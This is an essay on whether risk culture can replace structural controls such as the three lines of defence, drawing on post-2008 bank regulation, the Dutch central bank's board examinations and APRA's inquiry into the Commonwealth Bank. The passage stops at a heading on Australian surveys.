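# Risk culture as an alternative to structural lines of defence

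## What is risk culture, and how does it differ from safety culture and organisational culture?

Risk culture is the part of an organisation's culture that shapes how its people identify, discuss, take and control risk, including risk they take for gain. Ashby, Palermo and Power (2012), in *Risk culture in financial organisations*, trace the term to the 1980s and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea. Bankers, regulators and consultants took it up in earnest only after the financial crisis of 2007–9. Official inquiries into HBOS, Barclays and JPMorgan Chase described marginal risk departments and a general tolerance for broken limits. These findings led to the hope that better habits might succeed where formal controls had failed. Some people think culture can only make formal controls work, while others think it could partly replace them. The dispute began with banks and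 now extends to companies that develop advanced AI.

These formal controls usually follow a scheme called the three lines of defence. On a bank's bond-trading desk, the traders and their manager are the first line. They choose the positions and own the risk of losing money on them. The second line is the risk department, whose staff write the policies, monitor whether the desk stays within its limits (such as a cap on daily losses) and challenge trades or new products that look unsound. Power, Ashby and Palermo, in *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, a 2013 study of banks and insurers, mention one bank whose risk department could block a new product, a power the business side disliked. Internal auditors are the third line, and they check whether the other two did their jobs. All of this is structure, meaning roles, reporting lines, limits, vetoes and audits that apply whatever the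 people in them believe, so even a trader who thinks a loss limit is silly is supposed to be bound by it.

Formal risk limits do not always constrain staff. When a US Senate subcommittee examined the "whale trades" at JPMorgan Chase, a bank with a reputation for excellent risk management, it found that staff routinely disregarded breaches of risk limits and often played down risk metrics that should have worried them. The bank had limits in place, so the limits alone cannot explain what happened.

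Suppose an engineer sees an odd test result the afternoon before a product launch. The test failed once and then passed on two reruns, and nobody else has noticed. Someone thinking in terms of the three lines of defence would ask whether a failed run obliges her to stop and report, whether anyone outside the product team sees the raw results and can delay the launch, and whether an auditor will later check that the failed run was logged. These are good questions with written answers, but the rules may not cover a result that is odd rather than plainly out of bounds. If they don't, whether anyone else hears about it that night depends on what she and her colleagues regard as normal.

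### Organisational culture and Schein's three levels

Safety researchers and bank regulators have borrowed from the American organisational psychologist Edgar Schein's account of organisational culture more than from any other. Schein defined a group's culture as "a pattern of shared basic assumptions" that the group learned while solving its problems, and that worked well enough for members to teach it to newcomers as the right way to perceive, think and feel. On this definition, a group keeps an assumption because things went fine when people acted on it.

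Schein arranged culture in three levels, which Guldenmund (2010) applied to safety in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*. The outermost level consists of artefacts, which a visitor could observe or collect, such as documents and behaviour. The middle level consists of espoused values, the values people claim to hold. Guldenmund puts official policy here, along with remarks that begin "we always" and the answers staff give to questionnaires. The core consists of basic assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they cannot report them. Guldenmund therefore concludes that it is no use asking people directly about the core of their own culture. It tends to become visible only when members meet a group that does things differently or when somebody tries to change them.

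In the engineer's company, the artefacts would include the test log, the launch checklist and the practice of rerunning failed tests without writing anything down. The espoused value might be the chief executive's statement that anyone may stop a launch. The assumption could be that a test which fails once and passes twice is a faulty test. Nobody has announced this, but if several earlier products launched after such results and worked, the engineer has learned it the way Schein describes. She could sincerely endorse the chief executive's statement and still go home without telling anyone about the failed test, because it would not occur to her that the statement applied.

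Guldenmund sets out a cycle by which an outsider could find that assumption. The researcher collects artefacts and espoused values, proposes an assumption that would explain them, predicts a situation in which it ought to show, then checks the prediction and revises the assumption. The researcher stops when more data add nothing, when a relevant group demonstrably shares the assumption, and when the result answers the question that prompted the study. Guldenmund also questions whether a second researcher would decipher the same culture in the same way, an issue Schein did not address explicitly. This matters to anyone who wants to rely on culture as a control, because assessments of culture may be less repeatable than a count of limit breaches, on which two competent auditors should agree.

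### Safety culture and safety climate

The term "safety culture" comes from a report that the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, wrote after the Chernobyl nuclear explosion in 1986. The group returned to the subject in a 1991 report. Guldenmund writes that social scientists seized on the term because it let them study the less tangible parts of human behaviour that often precede a disaster. In this report, safety culture means the part of organisational culture that shapes how people treat hazards, where the aim is to avoid harm.

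The term "safety culture" combines a value with a concept that is mostly used descriptively. Sociologists and anthropologists mostly try to describe cultures without judging them, and in their sense every organisation has one. Safety, however, is a value, and a culture that gets people killed is a bad one. Guldenmund calls the marriage of the two unhappy but prolific, and describes two ways in which writers have tried to save it. Some, including the advisory group in 1991, treat safety culture as a state that an organisation has or has not reached. Others rank safety cultures in stages from worse to better. This is why a nuclear inspector who says a company has no safety culture is making a serious accusation, while an anthropologist would find the statement close to a contradiction. Much of the confusion in later debates comes from switching between describing a culture and judging it.

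The term "safety climate" is older than "safety culture". Dov Zohar introduced it in 1980, six years before Chernobyl, according to *Conceptualizing the Contextual Dynamics of Safety Climate and Safety Culture Research* (Li, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2022). Safety climate means employees' shared perceptions of how highly their organisation prioritises safety, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire at one point in time. Safety culture is the deeper pattern that helps to produce those perceptions.

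Not everyone distinguishes safety culture from safety climate in this way. Li and colleagues report that some scholars treat climate as one component of a wider safety culture. Others treat the two as parallel, with senior managers creating the conditions through culture and middle and lower managers responsible for climate. Li and colleagues also compared 1,135 papers published up to 2018 with either term in the title. They found that climate researchers put more effort into developing and validating questionnaires, while culture researchers more often linked such measurements to how the organisation is managed.

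Had someone given the engineer's team a climate questionnaire that morning, it might have asked whether their manager puts safety ahead of the schedule. Their answers would be informative about this manager and this month, and they might look worse after a fortnight of late nights. They would probably not bring out the assumption about tests that fail once, since the team does not think of that as a safety matter at all. (Whether climate scores forecast accidents anyway is an empirical question, and a measure can miss the deep level and still predict.)

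### How the definitions of risk culture differ

Most definitions of risk culture come from trade bodies, regulators and consultants. The Institute of International Finance, an association of large financial firms, published the most influential one in 2009 and repeated it in *Governance for Strengthened Risk Management* (2012). Ashby and colleagues collected it in 2012 with nine others, including those of the Basel Committee (which sets international standards for banks), the consultancy McKinsey and the Institute of Risk Management, a professional body. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, included a definition in the draft of its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2013).

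| Who | What risk culture consists of | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of International Finance, 2009 wording | Norms and traditions of behaviour, in individuals and in groups | The way people identify, understand, discuss and act on the risks the firm faces and those it takes |
| McKinsey, 2010 | Norms of behaviour | The collective ability to identify, understand, openly discuss and act on current and future risks |
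| Basel Committee, 2011 | Values, attitudes, competencies and behaviour, individual and corporate | The firm's commitment to managing operational risk, and its style of doing so |
| Institute of Risk Management, 2012 | Values, beliefs, knowledge and understanding about risk that a group shares | Not specified |
| Financial Stability Board, 2013 draft | Norms of behaviour | Almost word for word as in McKinsey's definition |

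The Financial Stability Board's draft credited its definition of risk culture to the Institute of International Finance, but the wording is much closer to McKinsey's. The error matters because the two definitions are not equivalent. The Institute wrote of the "way" people deal with risk, which can be good or bad. McKinsey wrote of an "ability", which implies that more is better. The Institute also named both the risks a firm takes and those that confront it. McKinsey's phrase "current and future risks" blurs that distinction, and with it the main difference between risk culture and safety culture. McKinsey also called culture the "last line of defence in grave situations", which puts it behind the formal lines rather than in place of them.

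According to the trade magazine *Risk*, the Financial Stability Board's final *Guidance* (2014) acknowledged that no single definition of risk culture exists and referred readers to the Institute's 2009 report. The board also declined to set a "target" culture, but gave supervisors a framework for judging whether a firm's culture is sound. This is slightly awkward, because supervisors need some idea of what a sound culture looks like to make that judgement.

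Ashby and colleagues also noticed that nearly all the definitions on the list concern behaviour towards risk, and that none of the practitioners' definitions keeps Schein's idea of culture as something a group learns over time. The practitioners' definitions break culture into separate dimensions, which makes it easier to measure and manage. The three researchers chose not to add a definition of their own. In the 2013 study, Power and colleagues went further and called the search for a clear line between culture and risk culture "pointless". They see risk culture as a way of looking at an organisation's culture with questions about risk in mind. This seems right, and one can still discuss the part of a culture that bears on risk without supposing that it is separate from the rest.

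### Harm to avoid and risk to accept

Risk culture has to cover how much risk people should accept in return for a gain, a question that safety culture mostly leaves aside, because a bank that took no risk would make no loans. Power and colleagues place organisations on a range between total control and total risk. A firm that moves too far towards risk faces catastrophe, while one that moves too far towards control declines slowly as it misses opportunities and cannot cover its costs. Between these extremes is a "bandwidth" that the organisation has authorised. Under this model's unusual definition of recklessness, a firm is reckless if it strays outside its own bandwidth, but not if it knowingly takes large risks within it.

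Risk culture differs from safety culture, though people can exaggerate the difference. Safety specialists also recognise a trade-off between production and protection. James Reason, a psychologist who wrote a standard work on organisational accidents, explained that spending too much on protection puts a plant out of business, while spending too little eventually leads to an accident. The two cultures differ in what they count as success. Safety specialists reluctantly accept hazards as a by-product of production, whereas a trader or an insurer takes on risk because that is what customers and investors pay for.

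Safety culture concerns whether people treat the engineer's failed run as a possible hazard and keep looking until someone can explain it. Risk culture also concerns whether the company has decided what chance of failure it will accept to launch on time, whether the engineer knows what it decided, and whether the people who approve the launch know about the failed run when they approve it. If they hear her out, estimate the chance of a defect, find it within what the company has agreed to accept, and launch, they may have a sound risk culture even though a safety inspector would strongly object. A company that postpones every launch for a month over every odd reading may satisfy the inspector but have a poor risk culture.

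In their reply to the draft *Guidance*, Ashby, Power and Palermo complained to the Financial Stability Board that regulators were equating prudence with good risk culture. They asked the board to describe a firm that takes risk aggressively but still has a sound culture. Such a firm would have clear values, clear accountability and an appetite for risk that staff, regulators and shareholders all understood. If society did not want such a firm to exist, they argued, the problem would be a gap between society's appetite for risk and the directors', and it would be misleading to call that a cultural problem.

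The argument is good, and it has an implication that the paper does not develop. If a firm can have an excellent risk culture and still run risks that outsiders would refuse, then culture alone cannot protect those outsiders. This matters little when the losses fall on shareholders who chose the risks, but a great deal when a failed launch can injure people who had no part in the decision. In that case, someone outside the firm must have a say in how wide the bandwidth is.

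### Does an organisation have a culture, or is it one?

An older disagreement underlies these definitions. Many managers, consultants and regulators treat culture as something an organisation has, much as it has a building or a brand. On this view, leaders can compare the present culture with the one they want and close the gap. The Institute of International Finance holds that a firm's culture can change over time and that the board and senior managers are responsible for changing it, through training, staff surveys and pay, though it warns that the work takes years. Tapestry Networks' *Developing effective and sustainable risk cultures in banks* (2014), which came out of a network of bank directors and supervisors, makes the same assumption when it says the goal is to "instill" an appropriate culture throughout the organisation.

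On the other view, an organisation *is* a culture, or more often several. What outsiders call its culture is people making sense of their work together. Managers take part in this like everyone else, so they cannot redesign it from outside. The Swedish management scholar Mats Alvesson, whom Power and colleagues cite at length, suspects that programmes of cultural engineering appeal to managers' fantasies of omnipotence. His more practical objection is that people join, leave, age and get promoted while a programme runs, so the culture it is meant to change keeps changing. Guldenmund summarises three positions that the organisational scholar Joanne Martin distinguished on how much unity to expect. An organisation may have one substantial culture, a set of subcultures, or nothing so stable, only members who continually have to work out what is going on. The engineer's test team may regard a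 failed run as a puzzle while the sales team regards it as an obstacle, and a company-wide average would describe neither team's view.

What does each view imply for a company that wants to replace structure with culture?

If culture is something an organisation has and can build, it could conceivably replace structural lines of defence. With careful selection, training and rewards, people might eventually do unprompted what risk limits used to require. But the tools for building culture, such as surveys, compulsory courses and bonus rules, are themselves formal. A company that replaced its risk department with these tools would be exchanging one kind of structure for another. The Institute of International Finance recommends a stronger culture alongside a stronger chief risk officer and stronger board committees.

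If an organisation is its culture, culture is a less promising replacement for structural lines of defence. Nobody can specify the new culture in advance or be sure of establishing it, and where there are several subcultures, nobody knows which will shape the response to an unexpected result. But structure also depends on culture, since a veto does nothing if the person who holds it would be embarrassed to use it. Power and colleagues point out that HBOS failed despite having a central risk department and apparently strong risk governance. They add that the three lines model became the norm without any clear evidence to support it. In their account, much of what matters happens where the first and second lines meet and depends on individuals whom both sides find credible, which they say is as much a question of culture as of formal structure.

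Organisations can plainly change their culture deliberately, though less precisely than the engineers of culture believe, and some critics of those engineers are wrong to write as if such change were impossible. In a study by Jeremy Dent (1991), retold by Power and colleagues, the leaders of a British railway appointed "business managers" outside the main chain of command and let the arrangement evolve. These managers began with only a vague idea of a business railway, but over time they used the formal accounting systems to win a say in decisions, and people came to think of the railway as a business. Guldenmund suggests a similar route for safety, in which an organisation changes some circumstances, shows repeatedly that the change helps, and lets beliefs change in response.

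In the railway case, culture changed through structure. Accounts from financial firms fit this pattern. When Power and colleagues asked about risk culture, they expected to hear about ethics and incentives, but much of what they heard concerned reporting lines, new oversight units and better risk data. These accounts may be skewed, since most of the sixty or so people they met were senior risk staff, who have professional reasons to think of culture in terms of a bigger risk department. Still, the accounts show little sign of a culture that developed without formal arrangements to support it.

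Suppose the engineer's company decides that its people are so conscientious that it no longer needs the independent launch veto. Behaviour may not change at first, because staff who remember the veto will still report odd results. They learned to do so when someone independent could act on those reports. People who join next year will instead learn from how they see colleagues handle a failed test the day before a launch.

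## Why did bank regulators turn to culture after 2008, and did they mean it to replace structure?

Bank regulators turned to culture because the banks that got into trouble already had risk departments, limits and models, which people had worked around or ignored. They did not mean culture to replace those controls. The Financial Stability Board assumed in its *Guidance* of 7 April 2014, the main international text on the subject, that a bank has independent risk and audit departments, and asked whether people in the bank listen to them.

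### The diagnosis

In the November 2013 draft of that text, the Financial Stability Board wrote that failures in risk culture "are often considered a root cause" of the financial crisis and of later scandals, and gave two examples. One was the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' own estimates of their borrowing costs. Staff at several banks, who were trusted to submit honest estimates, had shaded them to suit themselves, which a cap on daily losses would not have caught. The other was the London Whale case, named after the nickname of a JPMorgan Chase trader. The bank had limits in place, but staff disregarded the breaches.

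Power and colleagues describe how this could happen in firms full of formal controls. Before the crisis, many people in financial firms did not know or did not care how much risk the whole organisation was running. Control departments were fragmented or ignored, while the departments that earned revenue had "star status". Ashby, Power and Palermo write in *Feedback on the FSB's Consultative Document* that regulators had spent years focused almost exclusively on risk models and capital rules. Some insurers told the three researchers, with amusement, that they had been under pressure before the crisis to adopt value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a firm might lose in a bad period. Many banks already used these models, which did little to help them in the crisis.

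The turn to culture partly revived an older style of supervision. One supervisor told Tapestry Networks that the new approach "looks like supervision did decades ago", with its attention to people over models. Julie Dickson, who headed Canada's financial supervisor and chaired the group responsible for the guidance, said in the Financial Stability Board's press release that risk culture had "long been an informal part of supervision". Supervisors had often formed a view of a bank's attitude to risk without telling its directors which habits worried them. Now they were to state that view explicitly and early.

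The Financial Stability Board's draft said weak risk culture was "often considered" a root cause of the crisis, but cited no evidence for this opinion. In its April 2014 press release, the Board dropped the hedge and called weak risk culture a root cause on the grounds that it had led to compliance failures. That explanation fits LIBOR much better than it fits 2008, since a bank can comply with every rule and still own far too many bad mortgages. Ashby and his co-authors offer a different account of the crisis, in which firms took large risks without earning enough to justify them. The star status of revenue departments could also come from the way banks paid people, or from risk departments that were too weak to object, in which case culture might be a description of the problem rather than its cause.

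### What the guidance tells supervisors to look for

The guidance was part of a wider programme. In 2010 the G20 governments endorsed closer supervision of financial firms that were "too big to fail", and in November 2012 the Financial Stability Board recommended that supervisors find ways to assess risk culture formally. The Board issued the draft guidance together with its finished principles on risk appetite, the amount of risk a firm is willing to accept (Financial Stability Board, 2013). Supervisors were to look for the reasons behind their findings. For example, if inspectors catch the same desk over its limit three times, the supervisor should find out why nobody stopped the breaches and raise that reason with the directors.

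In the draft, the Financial Stability Board named three foundations that it expected large banks to have in place already:

- Risk governance covers the duties of the directors, the chief risk officer and the risk department. It also covers the standing, resources, authority and independence of the risk and audit departments, and an independent assessment of the whole arrangement.
- Risk appetite requires a statement of the risk the bank will accept, limits to go with it, and clarity about who sets them.
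- Compensation requires pay that reflects the risks an employee took on the bank's behalf, including risks that have not yet turned out well or badly.

These foundations "contribute to (but do not determine)" a sound culture. To judge the culture itself, supervisors were to consider four indicators together: tone from the top, accountability, effective challenge and incentives. The draft listed thirty-three specific signs under these headings. The final text renamed effective challenge "effective communication and challenge".

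Suppose a bond trader goes over his limit on Tuesday and by Friday has made the bank a great deal of money.

Under accountability, the supervisor would ask whether he faces the same consequences as he would have after a loss. The draft says explicitly that he should, and that a breach should affect his pay, responsibilities or career, up to dismissal. The supervisor would also ask whether his colleagues know how to escalate a problem, whether they can report discomfort about a product without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and whether the bank treats whistleblowers as its policy promises.

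Tone from the top concerns what directors and senior managers do about a desk like this one. Directors should have a clear view of which businesses are hardest to control, "such as unusually profitable parts of the business", and should expect someone credible to question the profits. They should track how quickly managers fix the problems that auditors raise, review near failures as well as failures, and have a way to limit the influence of dominant personalities. The Financial Stability Board called the right tone at the top necessary but "far from sufficient", because behaviour also matters in the middle of the organisation, where the trader's own manager may be pleased with Friday's figures.

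Challenge is about whether a risk officer who noticed the breach on Tuesday could object and be heard. The draft lists five signs of it. Two concern openness to dissent among staff and managers. The other three concern the standing of control departments: the chief risk officer should have the same stature as the heads of the business lines, should have and use direct access to the directors, and should work alongside compliance and legal staff with enough authority to control as well as advise.

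Under incentives, the supervisor would look at the trader's bonus, his annual review and his prospects of promotion, and at whether they take account of his respect for limits and his cooperation with control staff. The draft also suggests that a bank might consider its chief risk officer as a candidate for chief executive. (How much of the trader's behaviour comes from pay in the first place is a separate question, and an empirical one.)

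All this presupposes structure. A bank that closed its independent risk department on the grounds that its traders had become careful would lack one of the three foundations and most of the signs listed under challenge, even before a supervisor interviewed its traders. The final text kept this assumption. In its summary, the Financial Stability Board (2014) wrote that a sound risk culture supports good judgements about risk "within a strong risk governance framework".

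### The replies to the draft, and what changed

The Financial Stability Board published twenty-eight responses to the draft, many of them from insurers' associations and a few from individual banks, including HSBC and Deutsche Bank. Chambers (2014) replied for the Institute of Internal Auditors, which has more than 180,000 members and represents the third line of defence. He supported the project but thought much of the draft had "a slant toward risk avoidance", when the aim should be to take risk within the tolerance that directors have approved. He also observed that the draft gave supervisors little guidance on how to assess culture, and proposed interviews at every level, surveys inside and outside the firm, and workshops.

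In its line-by-line edits, the institute added internal audit to the passage that gave the chief risk officer and the risk department equal stature with the business and direct access to directors. It also added the heads of compliance and audit to the list of possible chief executives. An auditors' association has obvious reasons to want this, but the edits show that the auditors saw culture as more work for the third line, with more authority to do it. They also softened the penalties. Under their wording, staff would understand that breaches have "a potential impact" on pay, which would let a manager spare a profitable trader's pay after a breach, something the draft had ruled out.

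The Financial Stability Board revised the text after the consultation. Its summary of the final version refers to the "soundness and effectiveness" of a risk culture where the draft had "strength and effectiveness", and promotes "sound" risk-taking where the draft's introduction had "prudent". These changes partly address critics' complaints about excessive caution. The Board also gave integrity more prominence. In the abstract, the Financial Stability Board (2014) said that employees should "first and foremost" act legally and ethically, and it mentioned fair outcomes for customers. The draft had mentioned both only among the detailed signs.

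Ashby and his co-authors had warned that a firm could appear to have a worse risk culture than its rival merely because it kept worse paperwork. Under the final text, supervisors should still count a firm's willingness to document its culture as part of the assessment. The consultation did not settle whether anyone can supervise culture without rewarding good paperwork.

### What happened inside the firms

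Power and colleagues spent eighteen months studying how British banks and insurers were trying to change their risk cultures. They declined to define risk culture, which let them see how the firms themselves understood it. In addition to interviews, focus groups and workshops, they surveyed members of a professional body for insurers and another for management accountants, and visited an airline and a large industrial company for comparison. The fieldwork continued until 2015, according to LSE's *Influencing risk culture change processes in financial institutions*, and included sessions in which senior managers reacted to assessments of their own organisations. A study like this is a good way to find the tensions people face at work, but it cannot show which way of handling them loses less money, and the researchers did not claim that it could.

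Ashby and his co-authors found six trade-offs and declined to call either side of any of them healthier. The most important for the three lines of defence is whether the risk department should be a partner to the business or an independent overseer. Many risk managers said that business managers grew more open with them as they worked together more closely, and that they could then influence decisions before anyone was committed to them. The danger is that risk managers "go native" and stop objecting. Ashby and his co-authors reply that this fear rests on the assumption that people will put their own interests first, and they point to the airline industry, where pilots and engineers work very closely with safety staff. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because pilots are physically exposed to the hazards they ignore, whereas traders may have collected several bonuses before a loss arrives.

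Firms also faced a trade-off over how much contact risk staff should have with the business. Some relied on frequent informal contact, including conversations at the water cooler. Others, which had more respect for the three lines, thought that too much contact slowed decisions and blurred responsibility. None tried to measure how much contact there was.

The firms also differed over limits. "Sandbox guardians" enforced limits to support business decisions, while among "gold-platers" the limits and policies grew unintentionally into a system of their own. Yet every participating firm regarded clear and enforced trading limits as a core feature of risk culture, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that culture will make limits unnecessary.

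The remaining trade-offs were whether to hire consultants, how far to let the regulator's idea of risk culture replace the firm's own, and whether to change behaviour by appealing to ethics or by adjusting incentives.

The researchers used these findings to dispute several common beliefs about bad culture. In the press release for the 2013 study, Power and colleagues rejected as myths the ideas that deviant risk cultures were mainly responsible for the recent scandals and that a clear line separates strong cultures from weak ones. In their reply to the draft, Ashby and colleagues said they had found no compelling evidence that most people in finance are inclined to do wrong. They doubted that tone from the top was as important as commonly believed, since relatively few of the people they met raised it. They also denied that a firm needs a uniform culture, because some firms operated comfortably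 with very different subcultures in different markets. Barclays arguably let its subcultures diverge too far, but HBOS got into trouble with tight central control and little variety.

Some of these rejections are more convincing than others. The HBOS example refutes the claim that central control is enough. But the three researchers also write that some firms "functioned equally well" with looser structures, and elsewhere in the same reply they say that nobody can yet tell a soundly managed risk culture from an unsound one. If so, it is hard to know how they judged the looser firms, other than by taking the firms' word for it.

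In practice, the effort to improve culture produced more structure, including a more formal version of the three lines. Many people the researchers met favoured slow, organic change, but engineered change was easier to see. The LSE's later account describes risk culture becoming more "auditable" as firms adopted formal toolkits they had at first been sceptical of. Palermo, Power and Ashby (2017), in *Navigating institutional complexity*, conclude that the tools, the aims and the notion of risk culture changed together as people worked on them. A firm trying to improve its culture may gradually come to treat a survey score as the culture if the score is all it can show directors.

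### Substitute, support or result?

Hardly anyone argues that banks should replace structural controls with culture. Ashby and colleagues come closest, in a passage about mutuals, which are financial firms owned by their customers. In some mutuals, they found a sense of community and loyalty that supported sound risk-taking "without the need for incentives or other formal control mechanisms". This claim of substitution covers only those firms, and it rests on what people told the researchers, with no record of losses to check it against. Such loyalty may also depend on branches rooted in a town, which an investment bank cannot easily acquire. The three researchers asked supervisors to treat the three lines of defence as "a rough template" instead of a rigid standard, but did not propose abolishing them.

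Most regulators and professional bodies hold that culture makes structure work. The Financial Stability Board and the Institute of Internal Auditors take this view, as does the CRO Forum's *A Guide to Defining, Embedding and Managing Risk Culture* (2017), written for insurers' risk staff. The guide makes directors the owners of the culture, and has the risk department measure it and executives and the other lines of defence embed it. For example, a limit restrains a bond trader only if someone reports the breach and someone else is willing to act on the report. But the view is almost impossible to refute after the event, because people can blame any failure of a formal control on the culture around it. Testing it would require measuring firms' cultures beforehand and seeing whether the same controls then worked better where the culture was stronger.

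Jay Lorsch and Emily McTague took a third view in "Culture Is Not the Culprit" (*Harvard Business Review*, April 2016), treating culture as a result of how the business is run. Denison Consulting's *Fixing the Culture and the Business at the Same Time* quotes their opening claim that an organisation in crisis is usually in trouble "because the business is broken". According to MTP's *Culture is not the Culprit* (2016), they studied four chief executives, at Ecolab, Delta, Ford and Novartis, and divided each story into a business challenge, the actions the chief executive took and the cultural change that followed. For a bank, this would mean repairing the bonus rules and reporting lines first and expecting attitudes to follow.

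The evidence for this order of events is thin. All four cases are turnarounds under well-known chief executives, so they cannot show how often leaders make the same changes and the culture stays as it was. They also concern business performance, and the same may not hold for risk. MTP, a training firm that agrees with Lorsch and McTague, adds its own examples, but two of them count against their view. At British Airways, the chief executive's strategy was largely a programme to change how staff treated customers, which looks very much like working on culture directly. At Toyota, the quality system came first, but MTP also says that competitors understood the system for years and could not copy it because they could not create the culture it needed. If so, structure alone did not produce the culture at those competitors.

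MTP wonders whether Lorsch and McTague were attacking a view that very few people hold, and the same doubt applies to much of the argument about risk culture. Denison Consulting, which sells culture change and so has an interest in the matter, says a company should fix the business and the culture at the same time. Doing both requires little compromise, because the second and third views are compatible. Pay and reporting lines can shape what traders regard as normal, which can then determine whether anybody reports a breach. Supervisors who hold these views would both keep the trading limit and the risk officer, but they would start in different places with the trader who broke his limit and made a fortune. One who sees culture as a result would begin with the bonus formula, while one who sees it as a support would also ask why the risk officer kept quiet.

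## Can a supervisor assess an organisation's culture?

A supervisor who wants to know why a risk officer kept quiet about a broken limit can read the minutes, interview the officer and watch how senior managers treat people who disagree with them. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, has examined financial firms this way since about 2010. The Australian regulator has tried both a public inquiry and staff surveys. These methods are reasonably good for showing how people reached a particular decision or handled bad news, but much less reliable for judging the culture of a whole bank.

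### How the Dutch central bank examines a board

DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, a 2015 handbook for other supervisors, gives the fullest account of the method. DNB agrees that behaviour failed more than structure, and describes a medium-sized firm that kept breaking rules despite a fine and a clearer position for its risk managers. The firm's regular supervisors asked for help because there was "something about the way these people behave" that they could not grasp.

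*Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019), an independent study of the programme, describes how DNB built the specialist team that provided the help. Two members of DNB's integrity unit spent seven months reading research on organisational psychology, leadership and decision-making. DNB then recruited four organisational psychologists, two change-management specialists and two lawyers with banking experience. The team adapted Schein's three levels of culture into an iceberg, with visible behaviour above the water, group dynamics just below it, and deeply held beliefs and values ("mindset") at the bottom.

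An examination has four phases. In the first, the examiners read about the firm's business, committees, pay and staff surveys, and talk to the supervisors who deal with the firm every day. They form a hypothesis about what may be wrong. At one large firm, nobody could tell whether the executives or the supervisory board (the outsiders who oversee them) were in charge, so the examiners concentrated on the supervisory board. The examiners also choose one strategic decision to trace, such as a merger or a new product, and meet the executives to explain what the examination will involve.

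In the second phase they collect evidence in five ways:

- They read the documents behind the chosen decision, including board minutes and scenario plans.
- Each director completes a self-assessment, with questions about matters such as reflectiveness and social skills. Some directors have sent a curriculum vitae instead, or a letter saying that they do not understand the questions. DNB generally insists.
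- Interviews are the core of the method. The examiners compare a director's formal role in the decision with what he or she actually did, and press on any gap between words and actions.
- A survey of employees at all levels covers such things as whether managers act on the firm's stated values.
- Two examiners sit in on a board meeting. They pay little attention to the business on the agenda and watch who speaks, how often, whose remarks change the discussion and how much room there is for disagreement.

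At one firm, directors kept using the word "respect", so the examiners asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other and were too polite to criticise one another plainly, and they recorded this as a risk.

In the third phase, judgement, each interviewer first sorts the findings alone. The team then combines them and accepts a pattern only if it appears in several of the five sources. Colleagues who took no part in the examination challenge the conclusions, as do supervisors from the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets, which also oversees the sector. The team then chooses a rating of red, orange or green and faces a second round of challenge. Green means the firm needs no intervention for the time being, while red means it must change quickly and DNB may take formal action.

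The final steps are feedback, which DNB calls a "challenging dialogue" with the board, and then monitoring. Conley and his co-authors heard of one director who was openly angry at the findings, but two years later the firm had made the proposed changes. At another firm, the follow-up found little change and lasting resentment.

### Do the Dutch examinations change anything?

By 2015 DNB had carried out more than fifty examinations, and more than half of the boards it assessed had serious problems. Typical problems included dominant chief executives and docile directors. DNB reports that some directors lost their jobs, and that boards began to involve control departments earlier and strengthened the second and third lines of defence. Attention to culture led to more structure, as it did in the British firms that Power and colleagues studied.

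The evidence that the examinations reduce risk is weak. A Dutch consultancy evaluated the programme by consulting directors of nine financial firms, outside experts and interested parties such as the finance ministry. According to DNB, the consultancy found the supervision professional and the method original and effective. These are opinions, though, and some came from people whom DNB supervises.

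Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, among them DNB staff, senior managers at supervised firms and outside advisers. They did not set out to measure effectiveness, and concluded that the programme's tangible effect "remains unproven". One banker called the examination "very fruitful", even though he disliked its remarks about his own leadership. Another said "No" when asked whether he could imagine any programme on culture that worked. Several bankers declined to be interviewed, and the researchers note that some of them may have had bad experiences. DNB could even have achieved most in those cases, because firms may resent being forced to change.

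DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) looks back at 19 banks, nine of them foreign, that the supervisor had examined since 2015. Most had tried to improve their decision-making, for example by circulating information sooner and recording the opinions of control staff. At about half of the banks, however, control staff were still not involved enough. Critical discussion was less common at banks with an optimistic view of their own risk culture.

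That last finding is useful to anyone tempted to accept a firm's own description of its culture. The improvements are harder to interpret. DNB was assessing the results of its own work, and it usually chose banks that already worried it. Firms chosen at a bad moment often improve anyway. DNB also says that society came to expect more of banks over the same period. Without a group of similar banks that DNB did not examine, nobody can say how much of the improvement the examinations caused.

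### The inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, used a different method on the country's largest bank. It announced an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank in August 2017, after a series of incidents that included a lawsuit over repeated breaches of anti-money-laundering laws. According to the covering letter of APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) Final Report* (2018), a panel was to examine the frameworks and practices in governance, culture and accountability that had "contributed to these incidents". The three members were the chairman of a body that promotes ethics in banking, a company director and a business school professor (APRA, 2018).

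The panel concluded that years of financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank's managers. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018) quotes its finding that complacency had run through the bank "from the top down" and that the bank had become desensitised to its failings with customers. Kane (2018), in *APRA censures CBA for range of failings*, adds "inadequate oversight" and "unclear accountabilities". Complacency is a cultural fault, but unclear accountability is at least partly structural. The two can easily reinforce each other, since a manager who isn't sure that a problem is his responsibility has a reason to be complacent about it.

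APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. A bank must fund such an add-on with shareholders' money rather than cheaper borrowing, so its owners have a reason to want the problems fixed. The bank also signed a legally enforceable undertaking. Under the terms Commonwealth Bank (2018) announced, it had 60 days to agree a plan with APRA that addressed every recommendation and named the executives responsible. An independent reviewer would report to APRA every three months. The measures included working consistently with "three lines of accountability", which closely resemble the three lines of defence.

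The bank accepted all 35 recommendations, and APRA approved the plan in June 2018. The timeline in Commonwealth Bank's *Prudential Inquiry update 13th report* (2021) shows that APRA reduced the capital add-on in November 2020, before the bank completed the plan in 2021. The reviewer, Promontory Australia, had written thirteen reports by the time the plan was complete.

This is a thorough way to make a bank do what it has promised. The plan turned a diagnosis of complacency into a long list of tasks because a reviewer can check whether a bank has finished a task. But finishing the tasks does not prove that managers are no longer complacent, and they could in principle become complacent because they have finished them. The chief executive, Matt Comyn, acknowledged something similar when he said the bank now had to show that the changes were "sustained".

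### How the Australian survey compares firms

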